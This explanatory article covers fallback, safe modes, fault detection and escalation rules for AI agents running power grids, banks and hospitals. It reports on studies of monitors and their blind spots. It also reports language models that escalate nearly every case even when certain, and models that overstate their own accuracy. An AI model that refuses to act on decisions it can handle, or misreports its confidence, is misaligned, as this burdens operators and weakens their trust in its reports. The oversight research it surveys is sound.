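# Safe modes, fallback and graceful degradation for AI agents running critical services

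## What fallback means and where AI runs critical services

Fallback means switching to simpler software, a human operator or a planned stop when people can no longer rely on an AI system. It matters most in services such as electricity supply, payments and hospital care, where a wrong action or a sudden halt can do equally serious harm. Most of the vocabulary comes from older engineering in rail, aviation, spaceflight and process control. The newer element is the AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions over several steps, through tools or controls.

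Suppose such an agent manages power flows in one region of a grid. It reads voltage and current measurements, and it can switch lines, charge or discharge batteries, and tell small generators to raise or cut their output. On a hot afternoon, the readings from one substation become inconsistent, and more power seems to leave it than to enter. One line appears to carry 110 percent of its rated load. If that reading is right, the load must fall within perhaps fifteen minutes, before the line overheats or its protection disconnects it. If the reading is wrong, switching lines to reduce the load could overload a neighbouring line. The agent cannot tell whether the reading is right, and demand keeps rising while it waits.

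Whether the agent may stop depends on the process it controls. A system is *fail-safe* if stopping is safe. For example, some trains brake automatically when the air pressure drops, and a stopped train rarely hurts anyone. A system is *fail-operational* if the service has to continue through the fault, as an airliner's flight controls must. The agent in the example does both kinds of work. If it stops trading stored energy, the owner of the batteries loses some money, but if it stops regulating voltage, power keeps flowing with nothing controlling the voltage.

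A *safe state* is a condition of the service that keeps harm acceptably low and that the operator can hold for a stated time. Here it might mean keeping every line far enough below its rating to cover the worst plausible error in the suspect readings, until the evening peak three hours later. The time limit is part of the definition because the batteries that provide this margin will run down. *Safe mode* is a restricted way of running the agent, entered on a fault, that keeps only essential functions. The agent might keep regulating voltage using the sensors it can still cross-check, but issue no switching commands. *Graceful degradation* means losing functions in a planned order, starting with the least essential. The agent would stop energy trading before battery scheduling, and would stop voltage regulation last.

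People often confuse two further terms that involve a person, *escalation* and *handover*. In an escalation, the agent passes one decision to a human and keeps working. For example, the dispatcher checks whether the line is really overloaded while the agent continues to regulate voltage. In a handover, the dispatcher takes control of the whole process, and so needs to know the state of every line, what the agent did in the last ten minutes and what it was about to do. A dispatcher with a phone and a second set of readings might answer the escalated question in a minute, but taking over a region in the middle of a disturbance could easily use up the fifteen minutes that the line allows.

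Safe mode got its name in spaceflight. Radio signals to a distant probe take hours, so controllers on the ground cannot respond to a fault in time. Engineers therefore give the craft onboard fault protection, which halts the science programme, secures power and temperature, points an antenna towards Earth and waits for instructions. NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it passed Pluto, and its team needed about three days to restore normal operation. For the flyby, engineers had set up the craft to recover from a fault and carry on with its programme, because the encounter could not be postponed. The same machine could be fail-safe while it cruised and fail-operational when timing mattered. A power grid has no cruise phase in which it can suspend its work, so safe mode alone would not resolve the case of the suspect substation.

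### Where AI advises and where it acts

How important fallback is depends on how much authority operators give to AI. It may advise, prepare actions for a person to approve, or act without approval. People lose help when a system that only advises fails, but when one that acts without approval fails, something else must soon take over its work.

The Purdue model roughly sorts an industrial company's networks into levels, from devices on the plant floor up to office computers. The lower levels hold operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor and control physical processes. In joint guidance from December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, used the model to sort typical uses of AI by level.

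| Purdue level | What sits there | Typical use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, actuators and other field devices | Supplies data for training predictive models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or help hold a safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory control systems and operators' screens | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and records | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
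| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for office workflows, threat detection, analysis of plant data |

The agencies place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3. They place large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly at levels 4 and 5, often working on data exported from the plant. An agent that used a language model to operate switches would put that technology at the lower levels, where the agencies mostly place predictive models.

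Most of the AI tools that grid operators have described so far are advisory. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two machine-learning tools in use on the Texas grid. One forecasts battery charge and the demand of large flexible consumers, and the other flags anomalies in market prices. In the Chinese city of Pinghu, an assistant called Qihang supports the local distribution grid's dispatchers. One dispatcher told China Daily (2025) that, by the grid company's own figures, Qihang had cut the time for finding information by 30 percent and made the handling of critical operations over 40 percent more efficient.

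The best-documented agents built on language models are at California ISO, which runs most of the state's grid. In 2025 it began a pilot to handle requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance. By July of that year, Latitude Media reported, operators were testing four agents one at a time. The agents' tasks included picking out keywords from free-text notes, searching for similar past outages and writing nightly summaries. A year later the system was in production, according to *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* by Khuhro, an executive at OATI, the company that built it. Each night it goes through more than 500 next-day outage requests in under eight minutes, and a further agent watches critical outages continuously and raises alerts. Human reviewers see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

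Even agents that advise in this way need a fallback. If they failed one night, reviewers would have to go through the requests themselves, as they did before, which Khuhro estimates takes around 40 hours of analyst time for each day of outages. The account doesn't include how many of those hours the agents now save, so it is hard to judge how much extra work a failure would create.

On 12 June 2026, as solar output surged in Xinchang County, China, a dispatch agent in a pilot project ordered hydropower units to halt and changed the operating mode of five lines, which ended a reverse flow of power. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes the response as instant and the line adjustments as automatic, but does not say whether a dispatcher had to confirm any of these actions. The agent uses reinforcement learning, in which software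 learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, and nothing in the report suggests that it uses a language model. Elsewhere in China, a storage system turns a plant manager's plain-language instruction into a full charging schedule within seconds, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). That system already puts a language interface close to physical equipment, though a poor charging schedule will usually cost money before it endangers anyone.

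Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) at Idaho National Laboratory argue in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* that AI's authority should depend on the stakes. High-consequence actions, such as automatic protection of the grid, may need hybrid designs with fallback and manual conditions, while a customer's energy report can tolerate more automation. New York regulators launched an audit of AI use by gas, water and electric utilities on 17 September 2026. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*, links the audit to new risks for critical infrastructure.

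Finance has gone further towards automatic decisions, but it is hard to establish how far. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75 percent of firms used AI. According to The Stack's summary of the survey, 55 percent of uses involved some automated decision-making. About a quarter of those were semi-autonomous, with human oversight for critical or ambiguous decisions, and 2 percent of all uses were fully autonomous. Most models served functions of low importance. By contrast, CIO Dive reported that a June 2026 study by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy.

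The two sets of numbers measure different things. The Bank counted uses and the Alliance counted firms, so a firm with one autonomous agent among a hundred supervised tools would count in full towards the 93 percent. "Autonomy" may also cover anything from sorting email to moving money. In *An agentic bank?*, Alexander and Xiao (2026) similarly advise scepticism about banks' claims of adoption, citing the lack of a clear definition. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority are now updating their survey, according to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

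At BNY, an agent can read a client's overnight query about an unsettled transfer and pull the records. BNY and the Singaporean bank DBS use agents for this kind of back-office work, within limits, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026). Large US banks set stricter limits on outside agents, which may see a customer's accounts but may not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). British banks are racing to offer agents to retail customers. Reuters's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) gives the example of an agent that moves idle cash into accounts that pay more interest.

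Hospitals use AI in all three ways. Some tools give advice, such as prediction models that warn staff a patient may be developing sepsis and image-reading software that moves suspected strokes up a radiologist's queue. Language models draft consultation notes, which a clinician corrects and signs. A few narrow devices act without approval. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, screens retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and returns a result that no specialist has to interpret. Automated insulin pumps, which many patients wear at home, adjust the dose every few minutes using readings from a glucose sensor. They run on conventional control algorithms and already have a fallback for the problem of the suspect substation. When the sensor readings become unreliable, a typical pump returns to a delivery rate programmed in advance.

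### How agents differ from older automation

Machines acted without human approval in critical services long before AI agents existed. A protective relay opens a circuit breaker when the current stays above a set value for a set time, and nobody wants it to wait for a dispatcher's approval. The relay has only two outputs, and an engineer can write down beforehand what each will do.

An agent built on a language model produces text, which its tools turn into commands. It can issue any command those tools accept, in any order and with any values, so no one can list its failures in advance as they could a relay's. A reinforcement-learning controller usually falls between the two, because its designers fix the set of actions it learns to choose from. The language-model agent's flexibility can also be useful, as in the opening case, where it could search the maintenance log, find that a technician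 was replacing a sensor at the substation that afternoon, and so resolve a contradiction that no relay could.

Language models also fail differently from conventional controllers, because their wrong answers tend to look like their right ones. A conventional controller often fails noticeably, by going silent or raising an alarm, though a sensor stuck at a normal value is a familiar exception. Alex Anderson of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, whose talk Khuhro summarises, warned that language models invent data classes and may ignore instructions, for instance by replying in the wrong query language. Ordinary software will reject an invented data class, but it will probably accept a false megawatt figure in the correct units.

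Testing is harder too. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. One passed test is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a relay. Models can also lose accuracy when conditions move away from their training data. The agencies concluded that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. ERCOT had the same concerns but took a milder view. It considers language models promising as supporting tools under expert oversight, but says their probabilistic nature limits their reliability in critical applications.

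A relay sits in the substation it protects, but an agent's model often runs in another company's data centre. A network fault or an outage at the provider can therefore cut off the agent while the grid is healthy, and a new model version can change the agent's behaviour even if the utility changes nothing. California's agents run in OATI's own data centres. Khuhro also describes models that a utility can run on its own premises, which don't depend on an outside connection but give the utility more to maintain. Stewart and colleagues observe that smaller utilities tend to buy finished products and lack the bargaining power to have them changed, so these utilities may have little choice about where the model runs.

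The underlying problem is that nobody has a complete model of how an agent behaves. With a conventional controller, engineers can write equations for the controller and the process, then work out the limits within which the two remain stable together. They have no equivalent description of a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, so developers find out what it does largely by running it. Good records would at least make it possible to explain its behaviour afterwards. But *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who doubted that most utilities could work out which data an AI system had used, which steps it took and why.

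Suppliers have partial answers. OATI split its system into small agents so that it could check each one separately. Abhimanyu Thakur, a vice president there, told Latitude Media that this helps to prevent hallucinations, or plausible but false output. Separate checks reveal less about how the agents behave together, so the plan was to test them in parallel and then integrate them in steps. An agent can also pass its proposed action to conventional power-flow software, which calculates whether the grid would survive losing a line after that action. This is a real check on the agent's reasoning because the software applies fixed physical equations. But it uses the same measurements as the agent, so if the substation's readings are wrong, the calculation will be wrong too.

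## Detecting that something is wrong

A fallback can start only after a device, program or person notices the problem. A *trigger* is the measured condition that starts a fallback, such as a missed message or a voltage above its limit. An agent may also report low confidence, but it can be confidently wrong, so operators need triggers that don't depend on its judgement. Engineers rate a trigger by the share of real faults it catches, its delay, and its *false alarms*, which are the times it fires when nothing is wrong. Under the rules in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026), even an alarm on a faulty sensor is false if it comes before the fault begins.

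### Heartbeats, limits and physical laws

A *heartbeat* is a short message that the agent's software sends to a separate device at fixed intervals. If the grid agent from the opening example sent one every two seconds, a timer could start the fallback after three missed messages, or about six seconds of silence. A *timeout* limits how long a system waits for a single task. For example, a battery controller might wait thirty seconds for a new schedule and then keep to the old one if none arrives. Both methods catch crashes, network faults and outages at the model's provider, but they miss an agent that responds on time with a wrong answer. Heartbeats can also miss a frozen agent if a separate background process sends them. Engineers can avoid this by including in each heartbeat the sequence number of the last measurement the agent processed.

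Range checks compare a measurement with a fixed limit. Noise near the limit would make an alarm flicker on and off, so designers add *hysteresis*, which means the alarm clears only once the value has fallen some way below the limit. For example, an alarm with a limit of 100 percent of a line's rating and a hysteresis of 5 points would start at 100 percent and clear below 95. *OperAItor* (2026), which puts language-model agents in charge of a simulated chemical plant, uses such alarms. The plant's alarms fire before the protective limits are reached, so that the agents or an operator have time to act before an automatic interlock does.

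A wrong value inside the permitted range passes such a check, but physical laws can expose some of these values. A substation cannot deliver more power than it receives, so a balance check would fire in the opening example even if each reading looked plausible alone. To identify the faulty meter, the operator needs an independent sensor or a simpler model of the same quantity. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check AI output against vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. For example, a line carrying 110 percent of its rated load heats up, whatever the current meter shows. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that a component should explicitly report an "unknown" or degraded status if inputs are missing or contradict each other. Other software can use that status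 as a trigger, which it could not do with a confident guess.

### Slow changes and unfamiliar inputs

Some faults appear only across many readings. *Statistical process control*, a method from factory quality control, tracks a series of values and fires when they move away from their usual pattern. The two agencies give the example of a maintenance model whose predictions of equipment downtime start to include outliers. A common version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which researchers have also applied to clinical AI, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. It adds up deviations from normal, subtracts a small allowance each time and never goes below zero:

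Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

Here xₜ is the latest reading's deviation from normal, measured in standard deviations, k is the allowance, and the alarm fires when S exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a steady bias of one standard deviation adds 0.5 to S per reading and sets off the alarm after about eleven readings. A check on single readings with a limit of three standard deviations would rarely detect that bias. But CUSUM needs a known normal level, and an output that is wrong but within its usual range leaves the sum near zero.

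*Drift tests* compare a recent batch of inputs with a reference batch, often from the training data. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, monitored the inputs of a model that predicts which chronic patients will need hospital care. In mid-2023 the monitor found a shift in one laboratory value, which had little effect on the predictions because the model gave that value little weight (*A global log for medical AI*, 2025). The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) notes that drift tests don't require the right answers, but that the shifts they find may not affect performance. A drift alarm therefore usually justifies an investigation but is a weak reason to stop a service.

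Detectors of unfamiliar inputs judge one case at a time. Many of them use the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far a set of readings lies from its normal average, taking into account how the readings usually move together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

In this formula x holds the current readings, μ their averages and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each reading varies and how closely it follows the others. For two readings that lie a and b standard deviations from their averages and have correlation r, it becomes:

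D² = (a² − 2rab + b²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose a substation receives 100 megawatts on average and delivers 98, each with a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation between them is 0.9. On a busy afternoon it receives 120 and delivers 118. Then a = b = 2, D² = 0.8 / 0.19 ≈ 4.2 and D ≈ 2.1, which is not unusual. If the meters instead show 80 coming in and 118 going out, then a = −2 and b = 2, so D² = 15.2 / 0.19 = 80 and D ≈ 8.9. A range check would treat both cases alike, because every reading is exactly two standard deviations from its average.

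Distances between raw inputs mean less for images or brain recordings, where single values carry little information. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) instead measured the distance between features inside the trained network. This worked better than the paper's other methods for changes such as shuffled recording channels or altered sampling.

A distance still needs a threshold. A *conformal p-value* supplies one by asking what share of past normal cases were at least as unusual as the present one. Bahi and Masrur (2026), in *GridAnchor*, use this form:

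p = (1 + number of past normal scores ≥ s) / (n + 1)

Here s is the score of the present case, for instance its Mahalanobis distance, and n is the number of stored normal cases. If 4 of 999 stored cases scored at least as high as the present case, p = 5 / 1,000 = 0.005, and a trigger set at 1 percent fires. The distance of 8.9 would probably exceed all 999 scores and give p = 0.001, the lowest value possible with 999 stored cases. As long as new normal cases resemble the stored ones, this trigger raises false alarms on at most 1 percent of them, whatever the shape of the data. New normal cases can stop resembling the stored ones when the season changes or when a supplier updates the agent.

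### Error rates in recent tests

Bahi and Masrur compared detectors on a simulated rural grid run by three AI agents. One agent forecast load and generation, another estimated voltages, and the third, a very small language model, dispatched batteries and renewable plants. They inserted errors such as wrong units, swapped values and outdated data, then set each detector to raise false alarms on 1 percent of correct messages.

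| Detector | What it compares | Wrong messages caught |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility rules | Values with fixed ranges and rates of change | 72% |
| Bad-data test | Agents' values with a simplified grid model | 58% |
| Digital twin | Agents' values with a power-flow simulation | 56% |
| Autoencoder | Messages with a neural network's reconstruction of them | 77% |
| Self-consistency | Answers with those of retrained copies or repeated samples | 68% |
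| Self-consistency with tolerances | The same, ignoring deviations too small to matter | 86% |
| GridAnchor | Physical inconsistencies, learned from examples of errors | 81% |

The simple rules did better than the full simulation partly because the simulation could not check the forecasts it used as inputs. When no error was present, the conformal thresholds kept false alarms close to the intended rate. Bahi and Masrur measured 1.17 percent against an intended 1 percent. During an error, the detector flagged almost 17 percent of the correct values that arrived alongside a wrong one, against an intended 5 percent. It was much more reliable at detecting that something was wrong than at identifying the wrong value.

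Detectors that learn from examples may also miss faults that were absent from their training data. When the researchers left slow drifts out of GridAnchor's training, its score for detecting them fell from 0.90 to 0.24, where 1 is perfect. This result supports the recommendation in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) to test detectors on whole families of faults that their developers never used.

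Simulators can make detectors look better than they are. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, ran 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real sodium test loop, adding artificial disturbances to both. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, the better of two neural detectors caught about 90 percent or more of the disturbed readings for two of the seven disturbances in the simulator. On the test loop, it caught at most 12 percent for any disturbance. Older statistical methods, including Hotelling's T², did much better. The best of them caught essentially every disturbed reading for seven of the nine disturbances on the test loop. No AI agent was involved in these tests, but an agent's operator would use the same detectors on the same kinds of sensor.

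Machine learning can also detect electrical faults. In *Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (2026), a detector built from decision trees had a false-trip rate of 0.079 percent and a median delay of 1.3 milliseconds. It missed 2.1 percent of faults at onset and 0.007 percent of developed faults. These faults have a sharp electrical signature, but a plausible mistake by an agent usually has no clear signature.

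Results from clinical data are more mixed. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their drift test compared distributions of predictions, so it could run before outcomes were known. It found shifts when one hospital changed how often it ran two blood tests, and one of these shifts coincided with a large loss of accuracy for patients with nervous-system diseases. It found no shift when two hospitals upgraded another test. It also found none over the pandemic period as a whole, although a rolling 14-day window flagged April 2020, during the first wave. A two-week window suits gradual change in a ward but would be too slow for an overloaded line.

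Judging whether a single patient is unfamiliar is harder. *Unmasking the Chameleons* (2023) tested detectors on intensive-care records, where the unfamiliar patients differed from the familiar ones in, for example, ethnicity or the unit that first treated them. When researchers set the detectors to sort 95 percent of one group correctly, several misplaced 80 to 95 percent of the other group in most tests, compared with the 95 percent that random sorting would misplace.

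The amount of data also affects false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with no drift. With 50 records a day, the population stability index, a measure popular in credit scoring, raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it raised one on fewer than two days. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which compares two distributions directly, averaged less than one false alarm a month at every batch size. Singh also reports that stricter thresholds reduce false alarms but make detection somewhat less sensitive. However, the detailed counts are the same with and without the stricter thresholds, so they do not show how much the change helps.

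Larger batches do not fully solve the problem. In *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), false alarms on real data rose above the intended rate as batches grew, because the tests became sensitive enough to detect small flaws in their model of normal data.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if real faults are rare. Suppose one decision in 10,000 involves a real fault, and a detector catches 95 percent of faults but raises false alarms on 1 percent of normal decisions. A million decisions then contain 100 faults and 999,900 normal cases. The detector gives 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms are real. If every alarm started a fallback, the service would fall back almost 10,000 times when nothing was wrong. This is why CISA and ASD's ACSC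 tell operators to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.01 percent. A conformal trigger set that low needs at least 9,999 stored normal cases before it can fire. A stricter threshold also tends to miss more faults. *Toxicity Assessment in Preclinical Histopathology via Class-Aware Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) reports the same trade-off in detecting abnormal tissue, where pushing missed cases closer to zero caused too many false alarms for pathologists to work with.

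Even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms when a detector makes frequent decisions. Blakely calculates that a detector deciding every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent means about three false alarms a day and 1 percent means about 29. According to estimates in *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, as many as 85 to 99 percent of intensive-care alarms are false or clinically insignificant. *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi* reports that nurses came to ignore the monitors, changed their thresholds or switched the alarms off. False alarms eventually cause missed faults too, because people switch off the trigger that would have caught them.

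A *persistence rule* requires the warning to last. In the version that *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) describes, the alarm fires only if the estimated risk stays above its threshold for a set number of consecutive events. A second, independent check works in a similar way, since both have to agree. Applied to the million decisions above, such rules give:

| Rule | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
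|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Two readings in a row, with independent errors | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Three readings in a row, with independent errors | 86 | 1 | 99% |
| Two readings in a row, where half of false alarms recur | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| A second method that catches 90% of faults, with 2% false alarms | 86 | 200 | 30% |

A second reading is useful mainly when its errors are independent of the first's. Random noise rarely causes two false readings in a row, so waiting for a second reading filters it out. A miscalibrated meter gives the same wrong reading every time, so a second reading adds almost nothing. A different kind of check, such as comparing line temperature with current, helps more in that case because the two instruments seldom fail together.

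Waiting for an abnormal reading to persist also delays the alarm. With a reading every 30 seconds, requiring three in a row adds a minute. That is acceptable for the operator of an overloaded line who has fifteen minutes to spare, but too long for protection that must act within milliseconds. In hospitals, even short delays remove many alarms. According to *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023), a 14-second delay in an intensive-care unit cut false alarms by 50 percent, and a 19-second delay by 67 percent. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* estimates that ten extra seconds might remove 42 percent of low-oxygen alarms, but calls such figures hypothetical maximums because its data could not show which patients would have got worse.

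### Silent failure

In a *silent failure*, the inputs look normal and the output is plausible but wrong, so none of the obvious triggers fires. In the worst case that Bahi and Masrur simulated, a unit or scale error in the dispatching agent's message pushed the voltage at seven points of the grid above its limit. Every measurement was correct and no agent reported a problem. In their simulation, a physical check of the proposed action caught this error before anything moved. Most of the unsafe actions came from the dispatching agent. Only 3 of the 257 errors inserted into the other two agents led to an unsafe action, which suggests that the last step before the equipment should have the strongest check.

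Outdated data are harder to catch because they still obey physical laws. In Blakely's tests, almost all replayed readings went undetected at the 0.1 percent rate, both on the real plant and in the simulator. GridAnchor was also weak at detecting outdated messages. Timestamps and sequence numbers would easily expose an accidental replay, but an attacker who controls the data feed might forge them.

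The relationship between inputs and outcomes can also change while the inputs stay the same, which researchers call *concept drift*. If a hospital adopts a better treatment, patients with the same laboratory results become less likely to die, and a model trained on older records will overestimate their risk. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) simulated such changes with a model built from survey data on mental health and found weaknesses that standard statistical monitors did not reveal. Comparing predictions with outcomes would reveal them, but outcomes arrive late, after two weeks for the Toronto model and perhaps months for a loan.

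A monitor may also share the fault it is meant to detect. A sensor stuck at one value shows no change, and Blakely found that one detector that measures change rated stuck sensors as *less* suspicious than healthy ones. Detectors that compared levels found the same fault easily. Copies of a model can also share its errors. The self-consistency check on the simulated grid was the best at finding errors that researchers had inserted into forecasts, but it flagged only 19 percent of the forecasting agent's own load errors, because the copies had learned from the same data and made the same mistakes. Tests with inserted errors can therefore make this kind of monitor look much better than it will be in service.

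The same risk arises when one language model checks another. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) warns that when an AI judge accepts or rejects a clinical system's outputs, its scoring rules may miss the harm they should catch. A judge also changes when its developer updates the underlying model. Having the judge re-score a fixed set of clinician-labelled cases can reveal such a change, but cannot show whether the judge suits current patients. To check that, clinicians have to review new cases themselves, including some that the judge accepted.

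## Deciding whether to act or escalate

When an alarm flags a suspect reading, the grid agent must still decide whether to carry out its planned switching or escalate to the dispatcher. Escalating every decision would save the dispatcher no work, but if the agent never escalated, all its mistakes would affect the equipment. The better choice depends on how likely the agent is to be right and how much worse a mistake would be than asking the dispatcher.

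### The cost rule

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for this choice from two costs. Escalating costs c_l, which stands for the person's time and effort. A wrong action costs c_w, which is larger, and a right action costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

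which rearranges to

p < 1 − c_l / c_w

The right-hand side is the escalation threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 1 − 1/4, or 75 percent. An agent that is 90 percent likely to be right should then act, because the expected cost of acting is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 escalations. If a switching error could black out a district, a wrong action might cost 1,000 times as much as a question to the dispatcher. The threshold would then be 99.9 percent, and the same agent should escalate, because the expected cost of acting would be 100 escalations.

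Thresholds this high are hard to use. To show with 95 percent confidence that an agent's error rate is below 0.1 percent, an operator would need about 3,000 comparable decisions in a row without a mistake.

The rule also depends on the true probability of being right, but the agent has only an estimate. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. At a cost ratio of 4, an agent should escalate when its true chance of being right is below 75 percent. If it always overstates that chance by 10 points, it escalates only when the true chance is below 65 percent. In general, an overstatement of b lowers the effective threshold to 1 − c_l/c_w − b. An underconfident agent sends people decisions that it could have handled. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

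The same bias does more damage when mistakes are more serious. At a cost ratio of 4, the worst action that the overconfident agent lets through has an expected cost of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4 escalations. At a ratio of 50, the correct threshold is 98 percent but the agent effectively uses 88 percent, so the worst action it lets through has an expected cost of 0.12 × 50 = 6 escalations.

### When the person is fallible or slow

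The rule assumes that the person is always right, answers at once and has unlimited time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju do not treat fallible people, but the same comparison extends to them. Suppose the person errs with probability q, and that this error costs as much as the agent's would. Escalating then has an expected cost of c_l + q × c_w, and it is cheaper than acting when

p < 1 − q − c_l / c_w

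If c_l/c_w is 0.05, the threshold for acting is 0.93 when the person available to ask errs 2 percent of the time, and 0.80 when that person errs 15 percent of the time. An agent that is 85 percent likely to be right should therefore escalate to the more reliable person, but act without asking the less reliable one.

The value of q probably varies between decisions. Contradictory readings that confuse the agent may confuse the dispatcher too, and using the dispatcher's average error rate would then overstate how useful escalation is. But a dispatcher who can phone the technician at the substation has information the agent lacks, and may do better than average on these cases.

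Delay lowers the threshold further. If the dispatcher answers within a minute and the line can wait fifteen, the delay adds almost no risk. But if there is a 20 percent chance that the answer comes too late, and a late answer does as much harm as a wrong action, the threshold falls from 0.93 to about 0.73. The cost of asking, c_l, also rises when many agents escalate to the same person at once, because each question delays the others.

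*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a rule of the same form for a small model that can pass its work to a stronger one. The threshold at the end of the task is the stronger model's chance of being right minus the ratio of the two costs. If the stronger model is right 90 percent of the time and the cost ratio is 0.15, the threshold is again 75 percent. The paper also considers an agent that is still working and could wait for more evidence before deciding. In a simulation, a rule that ignored this option escalated 68 percent of queries, most of them at the start, and 93.4 percent of the final answers were right. A rule that put a value on waiting escalated 40 percent and got 96 percent right. However, waiting carried almost no penalty in that simulation and the helper did equally well on easy and hard queries, and neither condition holds for an agent with an overloaded line.

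### How language models choose

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families to find out which escalation thresholds the models use without instruction. The models predicted human decisions or behaviour in four datasets: whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve loans, whether readers would call Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth dataset, on moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, served as a side check. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to implement it or escalate. These were single yes-or-no predictions, so the experiment isolates the escalation decision but provides little evidence about long tasks.

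With each case, the researchers supplied an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model, for example that a lender approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. They varied this figure, plotted how often each AI model escalated at each level of accuracy, and fitted a straight line to the results. They call the accuracy at which the line predicts escalation half the time the model's implicit threshold. The last column below shows the cost ratio at which each threshold would be correct, calculated by applying the cost rule in reverse.

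| Model | Implicit threshold | Matching cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100 percent means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if it were certain to be right. None of the other thresholds is wrong in itself, because the researchers had not yet told the models how bad a mistake would be. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The thresholds for GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini differ by 38 percentage points, so a utility that swapped one for the other could see its agent escalate far less often with the same instructions.

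The researchers then removed the accuracy figure and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. Models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66 percent). Averages hid much of the error. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80 percent on average, close to the actual 78, but its estimate was 38 points too low in one loan condition and 27 points too high in one toxic-comment condition. Overconfidence did not always lead to rash action. Mixtral 8x7B rated its own accuracy highest, at 97 percent, but still escalated most cases, so operators have to measure a model's confidence separately from its threshold for escalating.

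Prompting helped most when it both stated the cost ratio and let the model reason at length. At a cost ratio of 4, Qwen3.5-9B made the lower-cost choice in 62 percent of cases with neither change. Stating the ratio alone raised this to 64 percent and longer reasoning alone left it at 62, but both together raised it to 79. GPT-5-mini went from 65 percent to 76 with the ratio stated, and to 87 with both changes.

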